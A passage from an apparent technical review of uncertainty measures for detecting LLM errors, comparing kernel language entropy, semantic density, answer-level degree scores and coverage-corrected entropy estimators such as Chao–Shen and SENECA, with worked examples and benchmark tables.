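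An $m \times m$ matrix of ones has one eigenvalue of $m$, and the rest are zero. Each block is such a matrix multiplied by $p_i/m_i$, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is $p_i$. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are those of its blocks, so its entropy is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, which is the semantic entropy. In the Zeus example with C in its own cluster, the block for A and B is filled with 1/3 and the block for C is a single 1/3. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the entropy is 0.64, as before.

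Other kernels can also express how close in meaning two clusters are, so KLE is strictly more expressive.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable kernel exists, but not that KLE detects errors better. That kernel has to be built from the clusters and their probabilities. The heat kernel is different, so it gives 0.88 rather than 0.64 when C is cut off. It approaches discrete semantic entropy only if $t$ is very large and no edges join the clusters. More importantly, a measure that can draw finer distinctions can also draw irrelevant ones or blur those that matter.

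Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, describe the second danger, which is that generic embeddings treat the options A, B, C and D of a multiple-choice question as similar, or the numbers 52, 53 and 54, although at most one can be right. They trained a model to state its own uncertainty, using either semantic entropy or an embedding-based KLE as the target, and then checked how well the stated uncertainty ranked answers by correctness. The rank correlation was higher with semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.40 against 0.27) and on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro (0.09 against −0.01), and slightly higher with KLE on mathematics problems (0.45 against 0.43). However, KLE gave a smaller average squared error on all three. These results are about training targets, and the kernel wasn't the entailment-based one, but they show that using degrees of similarity isn't always better than using clusters.

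### The original test

Nikitin and colleagues tested KLE with twelve models on five datasets, giving 60 combinations. The models were Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. All are now old. The datasets were TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD for general knowledge, BioASQ for biomedicine, and SVAMP for short arithmetic problems.

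Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0.1. Llama 3 8B labeled the low-temperature answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer, and agreed with human raters in 90 of 100 cases.

KLE with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 pairs. If the pairs were independent, 62% or more would be significant at the 5% level, but they aren't quite independent because they share three model families and five sets of questions. KLE won in 93% of the pairs with instruction-tuned models and in exactly 50% of those with base models. Nikitin and colleagues suggest this may be because instruction tuning makes token probabilities less reliable, and semantic entropy depends on them while the heat kernel does not.

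The AUROCs for the two largest instruction-tuned models show how large the gains are. The margins come from recalculating each AUROC on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

| Dataset | Llama 2 70B, SE | Llama 2 70B, KLE | Falcon 40B, SE | Falcon 40B, KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.01 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.02 |
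| Natural Questions | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |

The gains on BioASQ and SVAMP are large, but with Falcon the difference on TriviaQA is well within the margins, and semantic entropy does slightly better on Natural Questions. With Llama 2 70B, P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, comes within 0.02 of KLE on four of the five datasets but reaches only 0.76 on TriviaQA.

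A question about who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism in geology helps explain where the gains come from. Llama 2 70B correctly named James Hutton, and its sampled answers agreed, but some added that he was Scottish, some gave the year 1785 and some explained the principle. Under strict bidirectional entailment, only two of the answers were equivalent, so semantic entropy was high. Most of the pairs still had some entailment between them, which lowered KLE. Nikitin and colleagues found this example by searching for questions that the two measures ranked very differently, so it isn't typical. They also told the models to answer in complete sentences, which left more room for extra detail than one-word answers would have and probably favoured KLE.

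### Which design choices mattered

The 72% comes from settings that Nikitin and colleagues tuned on 100 labelled examples per dataset, except for SVAMP, where they kept the defaults. With default settings throughout, the heat kernel beat semantic entropy in 68% of pairs by AUROC and 62% by AUARC, compared with 72% and 70% with tuning. The defaults are usable, but the AUARC result only just reaches the threshold for significance.

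In a comparison of kernels over 48 experiments, every variant did better than semantic entropy. The heat kernel ranked first, the Matérn kernel second, a graph weighted with the entailment model's full probabilities third, and KLE-c with a heat kernel fourth. All four variants that included the cluster probabilities ranked below these.

Surprisingly, the full probabilities did worse than the coarse scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, even though they contain more information about how similar two answers are. Abandoning the yes-or-no cut seems to help, but the benefit does not keep growing as the similarities become finer. The kernels with token probabilities ranked low on average across both kinds of model. With base models, however, $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ beat the plain heat kernel in 60% of pairs, and Nikitin and colleagues recommend it for those models.

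### From whole answers to single tokens

KLE needs several answers and gives one score per question. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics within a single answer to find which of its claims are wrong. Its method, KTC, compares the tokens that the model might have written at each position. If the model has written "$1," and both "699" and "499" are likely to come next, the price is uncertain. A choice between "an" and "the" affects only the phrasing.

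For each position, KTC takes the 24 most probable tokens and builds a graph in which a high weight between two tokens means that they do not contradict each other. An entailment model would be slow, so Dentan and colleagues use word statistics from Wikipedia. They list the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after each candidate. Two candidates with the same neighbours, such as "699" and "499", can replace each other in a sentence, and KTC treats them as contradictory. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, synonyms average 0.86 and pairs of European countries 0.48, as intended, but the rule is crude and gives pairs of different animals 0.83.

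The heat kernel $\kappa$ of this graph is then scaled by the token probabilities, which stand on the diagonal of a matrix $\Pi$:

$$\Pi^{1/2}\, \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2}$$

Dividing this matrix by its trace and taking the von Neumann entropy of the result gives the token's score. This score is high only if several probable tokens contradict each other. A claim's score is the product of its tokens' scores.

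Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on outputs from 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. The main set has 9,359 human-labeled claims, and a larger one has 19,884 automatically labeled claims. The table gives each method's best result. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, averaged over the strictest thresholds, which catch at most 20% of the errors. CCP and SAR are earlier methods that use entailment models, and token entropy ignores meaning.

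| Method | AUROC, human labels | Precision, human labels | AUROC, automatic labels | Precision, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTC | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| CCP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| SAR | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

KTC has a clear lead in precision on the human-labelled claims but not on the larger set. Dentan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the larger set's automatic labels. That is plausible, but they also chose KTC's settings on the human-labelled claims, which may have inflated its lead there. The evidence for KTC's speed advantage is stronger. It adds under 6% to the time needed to generate the text and runs on a CPU, while CCP adds at least 46% on a GPU for a similar AUROC.

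Token probabilities matter more here than they did for whole answers. The area under the precision–recall curve is 0.40 with the contradiction kernel alone, 0.45 with the probabilities alone and 0.48 with the scaled combination. Averaging the two kernels, as $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ does, never did better than the probabilities alone.

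## How can one particular answer be scored instead of the whole question?

Semantic entropy, EigV and kernel language entropy each give one score to the whole question. If nine of ten sampled answers name one city and the tenth names another, the score is the same whichever answer the user receives, even though the tenth contradicts the other nine.

A confidence score, which Lin and colleagues write as $C(x, s)$, depends on the answer $s$ as well as the question $x$. For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, the simplest score is the probability of the chosen label. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the probability of the exact word sequence, but this splits the probability of one answer between wordings such as "Olympia" and "It was Olympia". The scores below measure how much support an answer gets from other answers with a similar meaning.

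The names vary between papers. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, refer to query-level scores and scores for a query–answer pair. Many other papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" as opposites. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same distinction as Lin and colleagues but treats the two as opposites for practical reasons.

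Scoring the whole question instead of one answer often does little harm. If the answers form two clusters and the user sees one from the larger cluster, a larger majority means both lower entropy and higher confidence in that answer, so both scores rank such questions in the same order. The scores diverge when the user sees a minority answer, or when a system generates several answers and has to accept or reject each one.

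### Deg and Ecc for single answers

Lin and colleagues' answer-level scores come from the same graph as the question-level ones:

$$C_{\mathrm{Deg}}(x, s_j) = \frac{d_j}{m}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{Ecc}}(x, s_j) = -\lVert v_j - \bar{v} \rVert$$

The first score is the answer's degree divided by the number of answers, which is its average similarity to all the answers, including itself. In the Zeus example, A ("Olympia") and B ("It was Olympia") score 0.83 and C ("Greece") scores 0.67. The second score is the answer's distance from the centre, negated so that higher means more confident. With an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.8, A and B score −0.41 and C scores −0.82.

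Deg and Ecc rank answers the same way when the clusters are clean, meaning that the answers within each cluster are identical and have no links to other clusters. For an answer in a clean cluster of size $n$, Deg is $n/m$ and the distance in Ecc is $\sqrt{1/n - 1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of samples. If $m$ is the same for every question, both scores depend only on cluster size. They can disagree only when some similarities are partial.

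Lin and colleagues tested these scores by using them to predict whether each of the 20 sampled answers was right. The table gives the AUROCs. EigV and semantic entropy (SE) have no answer-level version, so they give all 20 answers the same score. The last column shows the most an answer-level score could add, measured as the difference in AUARC, in percentage points, between an oracle given the correctness of each answer and an oracle given only each question's average accuracy.

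| Dataset and model | SE | EigV | Ecc | Deg | Room for gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 0.766 | 0.865 | 0.935 | 0.946 | 4.2 |
| TriviaQA, OPT | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 6.0 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2 | 0.898 | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | – | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.805 | 0.1 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 5.6 |
| CoQA, OPT | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.843 | 0.841 | 7.7 |
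| CoQA, LLaMA2 | 0.730 | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.768 | 0.6 |
| CoQA, GPT-3.5 | – | 0.722 | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.4 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.834 | 0.840 | 10.0 |
| Natural Questions, OPT | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 6.4 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2 | 0.735 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.766 | 2.6 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | – | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 1.3 |

With LLaMA and OPT, answer-level Deg beats EigV by a large margin, 0.06 to 0.09. With LLaMA2 the two perform almost the same, and with GPT-3.5 Deg does slightly worse than EigV on all three datasets.

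The last column probably explains the split. LLaMA and OPT often gave both correct and incorrect answers to the same question. LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5 mostly gave answers that were all correct or all incorrect, so an answer-level score had little to distinguish.

The gain also depends on having enough samples. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, answer-level Deg beats EigV by almost 4 points of AUARC with twenty answers, but by only 0.6 with three, when each answer has at most two others to support it.

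### Semantic density

Deg counts every sampled answer equally. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. Its semantic density (SD) is a confidence score, although the paper's subtitle includes the term "uncertainty quantification".

The idea comes from kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate how densely data points lie around a given location. The method centres a bump, called a kernel, on each data point and adds up the heights of the bumps at that location. Here the data points are answers, and the distance between two answers represents how much their meanings differ. An answer in a dense region is close in meaning to many probable answers.

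Qiu and Miikkulainen define an ideal space in which every answer is a vector $v$ of length 1/2. Two equivalent answers are at distance 0, two unrelated ones are perpendicular and so at distance 0.71, and two contradictory ones point in opposite directions and so are at distance 1. Their kernel is a modified Epanechnikov kernel. The original, in $D$ dimensions, is

$$K(v) = \frac{\Gamma(2 + D/2)}{\pi^{D/2}}\,\bigl(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2\bigr) \quad \text{if } \lVert v \rVert \le 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

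The fraction in front makes the kernel integrate to 1, but it depends on $D$, so scores from spaces of different dimension would not be comparable. Qiu and Miikkulainen drop the fraction. No two points in their space are more than 1 apart, so the condition on distance always holds and the kernel reduces to 1 minus the squared distance. It is 1 for equivalent answers, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones.

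In practice they never compute the vectors. They consider existing text embeddings poor at judging similarity of meaning, and an embedding model cannot encode an answer with the question as context. They use DeBERTa-large instead, with the question in front of each answer, and take the expected squared distance under its three probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_* - v_i \rVert^2 = p_{\text{contradiction}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{neutral}}$$

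The target answer, which is the one to be scored, has the subscript $*$, and $i$ is one of the reference answers.

The geometry breaks down when more than two answers all contradict one another. Paris, Rome and London do so as capitals of France, but three vectors can't each be opposite the other two. If Rome and London are both opposite Paris, they are at the same point and should mean the same thing. The calculation still works because it uses only pairwise probabilities, but the result is then a weighted average of similarities rather than a density in a real space.

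### Reference answers and their weights

Random sampling often wastes computation by returning the same answer several times, so Qiu and Miikkulainen generate the reference answers by diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search builds several answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The diverse version divides them into groups and penalises a group for picking the same tokens as earlier groups. With ten groups of one answer each, the first group picks the most probable token at every step, and the penalty pushes later groups towards alternatives.

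Since each distinct answer now appears only once, its frequency carries no information, and the token probabilities have to supply the weights. With $M$ reference answers, semantic density is

$$\mathrm{SD}(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, K(v_* - v_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the length-normalised probability of reference answer $i$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

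If A, B and C in the Zeus example have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Greece" is neutral towards the other two, then

- A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and so does B
- C scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60

If the entailment model called "Greece" a contradiction, A would fall to 0.80 and C to 0.20.

Length normalisation weakens the argument that these weights stand in for frequencies. A ten-token answer with a total probability of 0.001 has a geometric mean of 0.50, the same as a one-token answer with probability 0.5, although the model would produce the shorter one 500 times as often. In their experiments, Qiu and Miikkulainen also rescale the token probabilities with a temperature of 0.1, which makes the weights much more extreme. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, rescaling changes them to 98% and 2%. They list this step only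 for semantic density, not for the methods they compare it with.

### The link to Deg

With equal weights, semantic density is the average of $K$ over the reference answers. This is the formula for answer-level Deg with a different similarity, and it gives the same scores in the Zeus example, 0.83 and 0.67.

Lin and colleagues tried both $p_{\text{entailment}}$ and $1 - p_{\text{contradiction}}$ as similarities. The entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities add up to 1, so $K$, which equals $p_{\text{entailment}} + \tfrac{1}{2}p_{\text{neutral}}$, is the average of those two similarities.

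Entailment worked better than contradiction, especially on Natural Questions, where answer-level Deg with LLaMA had an AUROC of 0.84 with entailment and 0.73 with contradiction. Poor answers often don't contradict one another. Asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model replied "a large flock of birds" once and "Soldiers returning from battle" another time. These answers are compatible, but neither entails the other.

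For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest weighting each answer by its share of random samples. The result is the average of $K$ over all the samples, duplicates included, so this black-box version of semantic density is Deg with $K$ as the similarity. It needs more samples because the shares are noisy. With ten samples, the estimate of a true share of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16.

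### The original test

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven base models, all now old, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families, ranging in size from 7 billion parameters to Mixtral-8x22B. They used between 990 and 1,800 questions from each of four datasets: CoQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, which contains science questions. They judged whether each answer was correct by its word overlap with a reference answer.

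Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives averages over the seven models. Likelihood is the length-normalised probability of the answer, which does not account for meaning.

| Dataset | SD | Deg | Likelihood | SE | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.676 | 0.600 |
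| SciQ | 0.768 | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.576 |
| Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.580 | 0.555 |

Semantic density leads semantic entropy by 0.15 on average, but it leads Deg by only 0.035. Deg scored higher in the other two cases, Llama 3 8B on CoQA (0.795 against 0.738) and Llama 2 70B on Natural Questions (0.691 against 0.676). Qiu and Miikkulainen found that the models' sequence probabilities were badly calibrated in both cases, which hurts semantic density but doesn't affect Deg.

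The two perform almost equally well on Natural Questions. Lin and colleagues saw the clearest advantage for entailment on this dataset, so the half credit for neutral pairs may cancel out what semantic density gains there from token probabilities.

Semantic density also works with few reference answers. Qiu and Miikkulainen varied the number from one to ten and found that performance dropped only slightly as long as there were at least four. Scoring one target against ten references takes at most 20 runs of the entailment model, compared with 90 for a full graph of ten answers.

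Semantic density's lead is smaller outside question answering. On one-sentence summaries of 500 documents, it came first with six of the seven models, but its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, and it was never more than 0.02 ahead of Deg.

### Was the comparison fair to semantic entropy?

Much of the large margin over semantic entropy comes from the design of the test. Every distinct answer from the beam search was scored, so a question could contribute up to ten answers, some right and some wrong. Semantic entropy is a question-level score, so it gives all of them the same value.

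For example, suppose that three questions each produce one right and one wrong answer, and a fourth produces two wrong ones. There are fifteen wrong–right pairs. A question-level score can reach an AUROC of at most 0.70, by ranking the fourth question as the most uncertain, while an answer-level score could reach 1.

Removing duplicates makes the handicap worse, because an answer that the model would give once in a hundred attempts then counts as much as one it would give ninety times. Lin and colleagues used random samples as targets, so common answers counted more often, just as users would see them more often.

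The likelihood column also suggests that scoring the whole question, rather than each answer, put semantic entropy at a serious disadvantage. Likelihood needs no extra samples or entailment model, yet it beat semantic entropy in 27 of the 28 cases. But scoring individual answers isn't enough by itself, since P(True) also does this and mostly did worse than semantic entropy.

The input was also unsuitable for semantic entropy, which is meant to measure the spread of random samples. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer with probability 0.99 and another with 0.01. About 90% of the time, ten random samples would contain only the first answer, giving an entropy of 0. Diverse beam search is designed to produce varied answers, so it may well find the second. The 2023 formula, which averages the log-probabilities of the clusters, would then return 2.31 nats, more than the 0.69 it gives for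 an even split between two answers.

The 2024 formula weights clusters by their probability, so it should suffer less from this problem. Qiu and Miikkulainen also tested that version, and it did no better overall, with an average AUROC of 0.61 against 0.62. The choice of targets therefore probably hurt the results more. The 2024 version never exceeded 0.74 with any model or dataset in their tests, while Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 in their own, which used random samples and one target per question.

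Another experiment does support semantic density. Qiu and Miikkulainen calculated the AUROC separately for the answers from each beam group, so each question contributed one target at a time. Semantic density still did better than the other methods and was more stable across the groups. But the reference answers still came from beam search, so semantic entropy still had its second disadvantage.

A later test in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for semantic density over semantic entropy. It ran both measures on TriviaQA with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion. With all four models, semantic density scored less than 0.01 below semantic entropy, and it also scored below Deg. These figures need some caution because Ecc scored between 0.26 and 0.37 in the same test, which is much worse than guessing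 and suggests that its sign was reversed.

The comparison with Deg in the original test is more informative, because Deg did not use token probabilities and, from Qiu and Miikkulainen's description, appears to have scored individual answers. The average lead over Deg, 0.035, is a more realistic estimate of what the probability weights and the different similarity measure added. By their paired t-test, so consistent a lead would have about a one in ten million chance of occurring if there were no real difference. But the test assumes that the 28 cases are independent, and they share seven models and four datasets.

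### Can a fixed threshold work?

Semantic density always lies between 0 and 1, so Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that users can set a fixed threshold for rejecting answers. But a score doesn't always mean the same thing. Ten equally weighted answers each score 0.55 if they are all neutral towards one another and 0.10 if they all contradict one another, although no answer supports another in either case. Deg with entailment probabilities would give 0.10 in both.

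The scores aren't probabilities of being right. On TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found that semantic density had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of between 25 and 61 percentage points. Lin and colleagues note that their own raw scores are also hard to interpret, but show that a simple calibration step on labelled questions can turn them into realistic probabilities.

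Such a step depends on having similar questions to calibrate on. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share actually caught on TriviaQA was from that target. The table gives the average difference for Llama 3 8B.

| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Threshold set on mathematics problems |
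|---|---|---|
| Deg, question level | 0.041 | 0.169 |
| Deg, answer level | 0.038 | 0.141 |
| Ecc, question level | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Ecc, answer level | 0.040 | 0.098 |

Scoring individual answers made the threshold for Deg transfer somewhat better to new questions and the threshold for Ecc transfer less well. Either way, a threshold accurate to about 4 percentage points on familiar questions can be off by 14 points on new ones.

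## What is lost when token probabilities are unavailable?

When a provider returns only text, discrete semantic entropy (DSE) takes the place of semantic entropy (SE), with each cluster's share of the samples as its probability:

$$\mathrm{DSE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\ln\frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $k$ is the number of clusters and $n_i$ is the size of cluster $i$. If ten answers split into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the DSE is 0.90 nats.

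Some results published under the name "semantic entropy" are results for DSE. For example, the code of the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights all samples equally when the answers' probabilities are missing or invalid.

### The two scores detect errors almost equally well

Nikitin and colleagues report semantic entropy (SE) and discrete semantic entropy (DSE) results for their two largest instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B, on five datasets. To two decimals, the AUROCs are equal in six of the ten cases, DSE is 0.01 higher in three, and SE is 0.01 higher in one. SE does slightly better on AUARC, leading in six cases by at most 0.03.

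SE also depends on how often each answer appears, because it adds up the probabilities of all the samples in a cluster, so a cluster with six samples gets six terms. If every sample had the same length-corrected probability, that probability would cancel out and SE would equal DSE. Suppose instead that this probability is 0.8 for each sample in a cluster of six, 0.7 for each sample in a cluster of three and 0.5 for a sample in a cluster of its own. SE then gives the clusters 65%, 28% and 7% of the weight, while DSE gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and the entropy is 0.82 instead of 0.90.

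McCabe and colleagues measured how far apart the two sets of cluster probabilities are for five models on four datasets. They used total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.05 in the example above. Their averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.053, so using token probabilities usually changed the cluster probabilities very little. These averages include questions with only one cluster, where the distance is always zero, so the average distance must be larger on questions where the model's answers disagree.

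Token probabilities help when a small sample happens to include a very rare answer. If that answer appears once in ten samples, discrete semantic entropy (DSE) assigns it a probability of one tenth, while semantic entropy (SE) can use the token probabilities to give it less weight.

### Token probabilities contain more than SE uses

The near tie shows that SE gains little from token probabilities, but other methods gain more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses an answer's probability as a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.9, at least 90% of its answers mean Paris, so the entropy must be low. One sample is enough to show this, whereas DSE is zero after one sample however uncertain the model is.

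The method starts with a broad prior over how probability might be distributed across meanings. It discards every distribution that violates the lower bounds and averages the entropy over the rest. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models and four datasets.

| Estimate | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| DSE | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| SE, with length correction | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| SE, without length correction | 0.696 | 0.745 |
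| Bayesian estimate with lower bounds | 0.749 | 0.781 |

The Bayesian estimate is 0.07 ahead of DSE with two samples and 0.02 ahead with five. Not all of this lead comes from token probabilities, because the method also uses 200 extra questions per dataset to estimate how many meanings to expect.

Token probabilities can also be informative when all the sampled answers fall into one cluster, which makes both SE and DSE zero. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested a score called TopK, which combines token-level uncertainty with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. With GPT-5.4, TopK had a higher AUROC than DSE on all seven datasets. The gap was tiny on ambiguous questions (0.630 against 0.623) but large on SQuAD (0.745 against 0.481) and on reading handwritten cheques (0.812 against 0.500). Each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions,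 so the individual figures are rough.

### Small samples miss meanings

A more serious weakness of DSE, which SE shares, is that it underestimates entropy on average when there are few samples. Suppose a model is evenly split between two meanings, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two samples will have the same meaning half the time, giving a DSE of 0, and different meanings half the time, giving 0.69, so the average is 0.35. With ten samples, the average rises to 0.64.

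Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) underestimates the true entropy more when there are many meanings, because a small sample misses some of them. With ten samples, DSE cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but a model with 50 equally likely meanings has an entropy of ln 50, or 3.91 nats.

Ten samples can miss a meaning even when there are only five. McCabe and colleagues consider a model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five such meanings, the rarest appears 0.88 times on average in ten samples and has a 40% chance of not appearing at all.

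Ecologists have the same difficulty, which they call the unseen-species problem. Someone who catches ten insects of three species can't conclude that the forest has only three species. The best clue to what is missing is the number of species caught exactly once. The larger the share of the catch these singletons make up, the more likely the next insect is to belong to a new species.

### Good–Turing and Chao–Shen

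The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. Set one answer aside and ask whether its meaning appears among the other nine. It is new to them only if it is a singleton. With $f_1$ singletons among $n$ samples, the share of answers that would have been new is $f_1/n$, and this serves as an estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new. The rest is the sample coverage, the total probability of the meanings already seen:

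$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The 6, 3, 1 split has one singleton, so the estimated coverage is 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 3.3.

The last step, dividing by the coverage, assumes that unseen meanings are as likely, on average, as the ones already seen. Good–Turing estimates how much probability is missing, but not how many meanings share it. The missing 10% could belong to one meaning or to a hundred rare ones. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than seen ones, so 3.3 is probably too low.

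Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen used the coverage in 2003 to correct the entropy itself:

$$\hat{H}_{\mathrm{CS}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the cluster's share of the samples. The formula changes DSE in two ways. It multiplies every share by the coverage, which reserves some probability for unseen meanings. It also divides each term by the chance that a meaning of that size would appear in the sample, so that the rare meanings in the sample also account for similarly rare ones that it missed.

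Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* why dividing each meaning's count by the number of samples isn't enough by itself. A possible meaning that never appeared gets a share of zero, so the shares of the observed meanings are too high in total.

In the example, the shares become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. A meaning with probability 0.09 has a 61% chance of appearing in ten samples, so its term rises from 0.22 to 0.35. The total is 1.06 nats, compared with 0.90 for DSE.

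### The hybrid estimator

Good–Turing fails if all ten answers have different meanings. Every answer is then a singleton, the estimated coverage is zero, and the estimated number of meanings is undefined. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with EigV, the graded cluster count based on a graph of answer similarities. Their hybrid estimate of the number of meanings is

$$\hat{S} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{EigV} & \text{if } f_1 = n \\ \max(k/\hat{C},\ \mathrm{EigV}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

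A hybrid entropy replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with $k/\hat{S}$. For the 6, 3, 1 split, it equals the Chao–Shen estimate of 1.06 nats unless EigV is above 3.3. If EigV were 4, it would be 1.08 nats.

The hybrid only partly fixes the case where all the answers differ. EigV can't exceed the number of answers, so for ten such answers the estimate is at most ten, and usually less, even though the sample already contains ten meanings.

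### How much more accurate are the corrected estimates?

The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so McCabe and colleagues used SE with 100 samples as a reference. They compared it with three estimates from ten samples, using five instruction-tuned models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. The four datasets were HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO, a set of 131 questions, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, that each have several correct answers. The table gives the mean squared errors for two of the models.

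| Dataset | Gemma-2, DSE | Gemma-2, Chao–Shen | Gemma-2, hybrid | Mistral, DSE | Mistral, Chao–Shen | Mistral, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| POTATO | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The squared error averaged 1.04 for DSE, 0.70 for Chao–Shen and 0.51 for the hybrid. But the hybrid is still far from precise. Its squared error of 0.78 for Gemma-2 on BioASQ corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.9 nats.

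The reference is itself a plug-in estimate, so it should be slightly low, although McCabe and colleagues found that the last few dozen samples added little information. It also relies on the same clustering as the estimates. If the entailment model wrongly separates equivalent answers, all the entropies rise together, and this test would not reveal the error.

The correction can also overestimate entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.06. About one time in eleven, the rare answer appears exactly once in ten samples. DSE is then 0.33, and Chao–Shen raises it further, to 0.53, because it counts an answer seen only once as evidence of more unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues found three cases like this with Gemma-3 on POTATO. Each question had only two meanings in 100 samples, but both appeared among the first ten, and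 the hybrid entropy was about ten times the reference.

### SENECA

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, replace the Good–Turing step with one that depends less on the number of singletons. Their starting point is the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen meanings. If the true probabilities $p_u$ were known, the expected missing mass after $n$ samples would be

$$\sum_u p_u (1 - p_u)^n$$

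because each meaning contributes its own probability multiplied by the chance that all $n$ samples miss it.

The true probabilities are unknown, but a guess $m$ for the missing mass implies a complete set of them. The observed shares shrink to $(1-m)\hat{p}_i$, and the unseen meanings, of which there are an estimated $v$, get $m/v$ each. Putting these into the formula gives a new value for the missing mass. SENECA looks for the guess that reproduces itself:

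$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1-m)\hat{p}_i\bigl(1-(1-m)\hat{p}_i\bigr)^n + m\left(1-\frac{m}{v}\right)^n$$

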